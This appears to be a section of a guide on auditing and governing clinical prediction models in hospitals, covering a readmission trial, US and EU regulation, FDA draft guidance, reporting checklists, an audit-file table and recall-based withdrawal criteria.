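A trial by Marafino, Plimier and colleagues (2025) shows how hard it is to use predictions to improve patients' outcomes. They tested a machine learning approach to targeting care after discharge. They randomly assigned 9,959 low-risk patients at 19 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in California to usual care or to a programme with medication checks and weekly calls. The readmission rate was 7.7% in the programme and 8.2% with usual care, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. If the two groups were about the same size, the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 1.6 percentage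 points to an increase of 0.6.

### Other rules in the US and Europe

US hospitals often get predictive tools as part of their health-record software. From January 2025, a federal rule called HTI-1 required developers of certified record software to show users information about the predictive tools they supply, including the intended use, the training data, and the results of validation and fairness tests. In December 2025, the US health department proposed another rule, HTI-5, that would remove this "model card" requirement. Hospitals can ask for the same information in their purchase contracts so that they still get it if the requirement is removed.

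The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment under EU device law. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight, and the Act mentions automation bias by name. The original deadline for medical devices was 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as August 2028, so developers should check which date applies. EU device law applies in the meantime.

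For drug companies, the FDA published separate draft guidance in January 2025 on AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Under the draft, the company defines the question and the model's role in answering it, then assesses the risk based on how much the answer depends on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. For example, if a language model's count of side effects in patients' notes is the only evidence, the company needs much stronger validation than if experts also read every note. The draft excludes drug discovery, so it doesn't cover a model that only suggests which protein to study.

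### The audit file

The auditor should leave a file that lets someone else repeat the tests and decide whether the results still apply. TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting checklist that Gallifant and colleagues published in 2025, is a good starting point for generative models. Its 19 main items cover topics such as the model version, the data and the method of evaluation. For an encoder that only produces a risk score, the related TRIPOD+AI checklist may fit better. Both are meant for research papers, so a hospital has to add its own limits of use and conditions for withdrawing the model.

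The table gives the entries for a model that predicts death from discharge notes.

| Entry | What to record |
|---|---|
| Versions | The exact files for the weights and tokenizer, the code that prepares the notes, the serving software, any prompt, and the alarm threshold |
| Data | The hospital, dates, types of note and exclusions; how the hospital learned of deaths after discharge; any overlap with the training data |
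| Tests | Each claim as worded before the test, the number of patients and deaths, and the result with its interval, overall and by group |
| Failures | Missed deaths and their likely causes, notes the software couldn't read, and planned tests that nobody ran |
| Reviewer | Name, role, employer, source of payment, and access to outputs, weights and training data |
| Limits of use | The patients and decisions covered, and the uses ruled out, such as urgent decisions or refusing treatment |
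| Withdrawal | The results or events that pause the model, and those that end its use |

*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, recommends deciding before deployment who is accountable if the tool fails. It also warns that a tool isn't ready if nobody can explain what should happen differently when its output appears. The file should state who is accountable and what should happen differently in response to the output.

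The hospital should base its conditions for withdrawing the model on numbers it can measure. Suppose it requires a recall of at least 80%, and about 30 of the patients covered die each quarter. If the model flags only 20 of the 30, recall is 67%, but the 95% interval runs from 49% to 81%, so the shortfall could be bad luck. If it flags 80 of 120 over a year, the interval is 58% to 75%, and the model has clearly fallen short. The hospital could pause the alarms and investigate after one bad quarter, and withdraw the model if the yearly interval lies entirely below 80%. A new note template or a model update should also trigger a pause until someone repeats the main tests. The file should name the person who can switch the model off and describe how staff will identify these patients without it.
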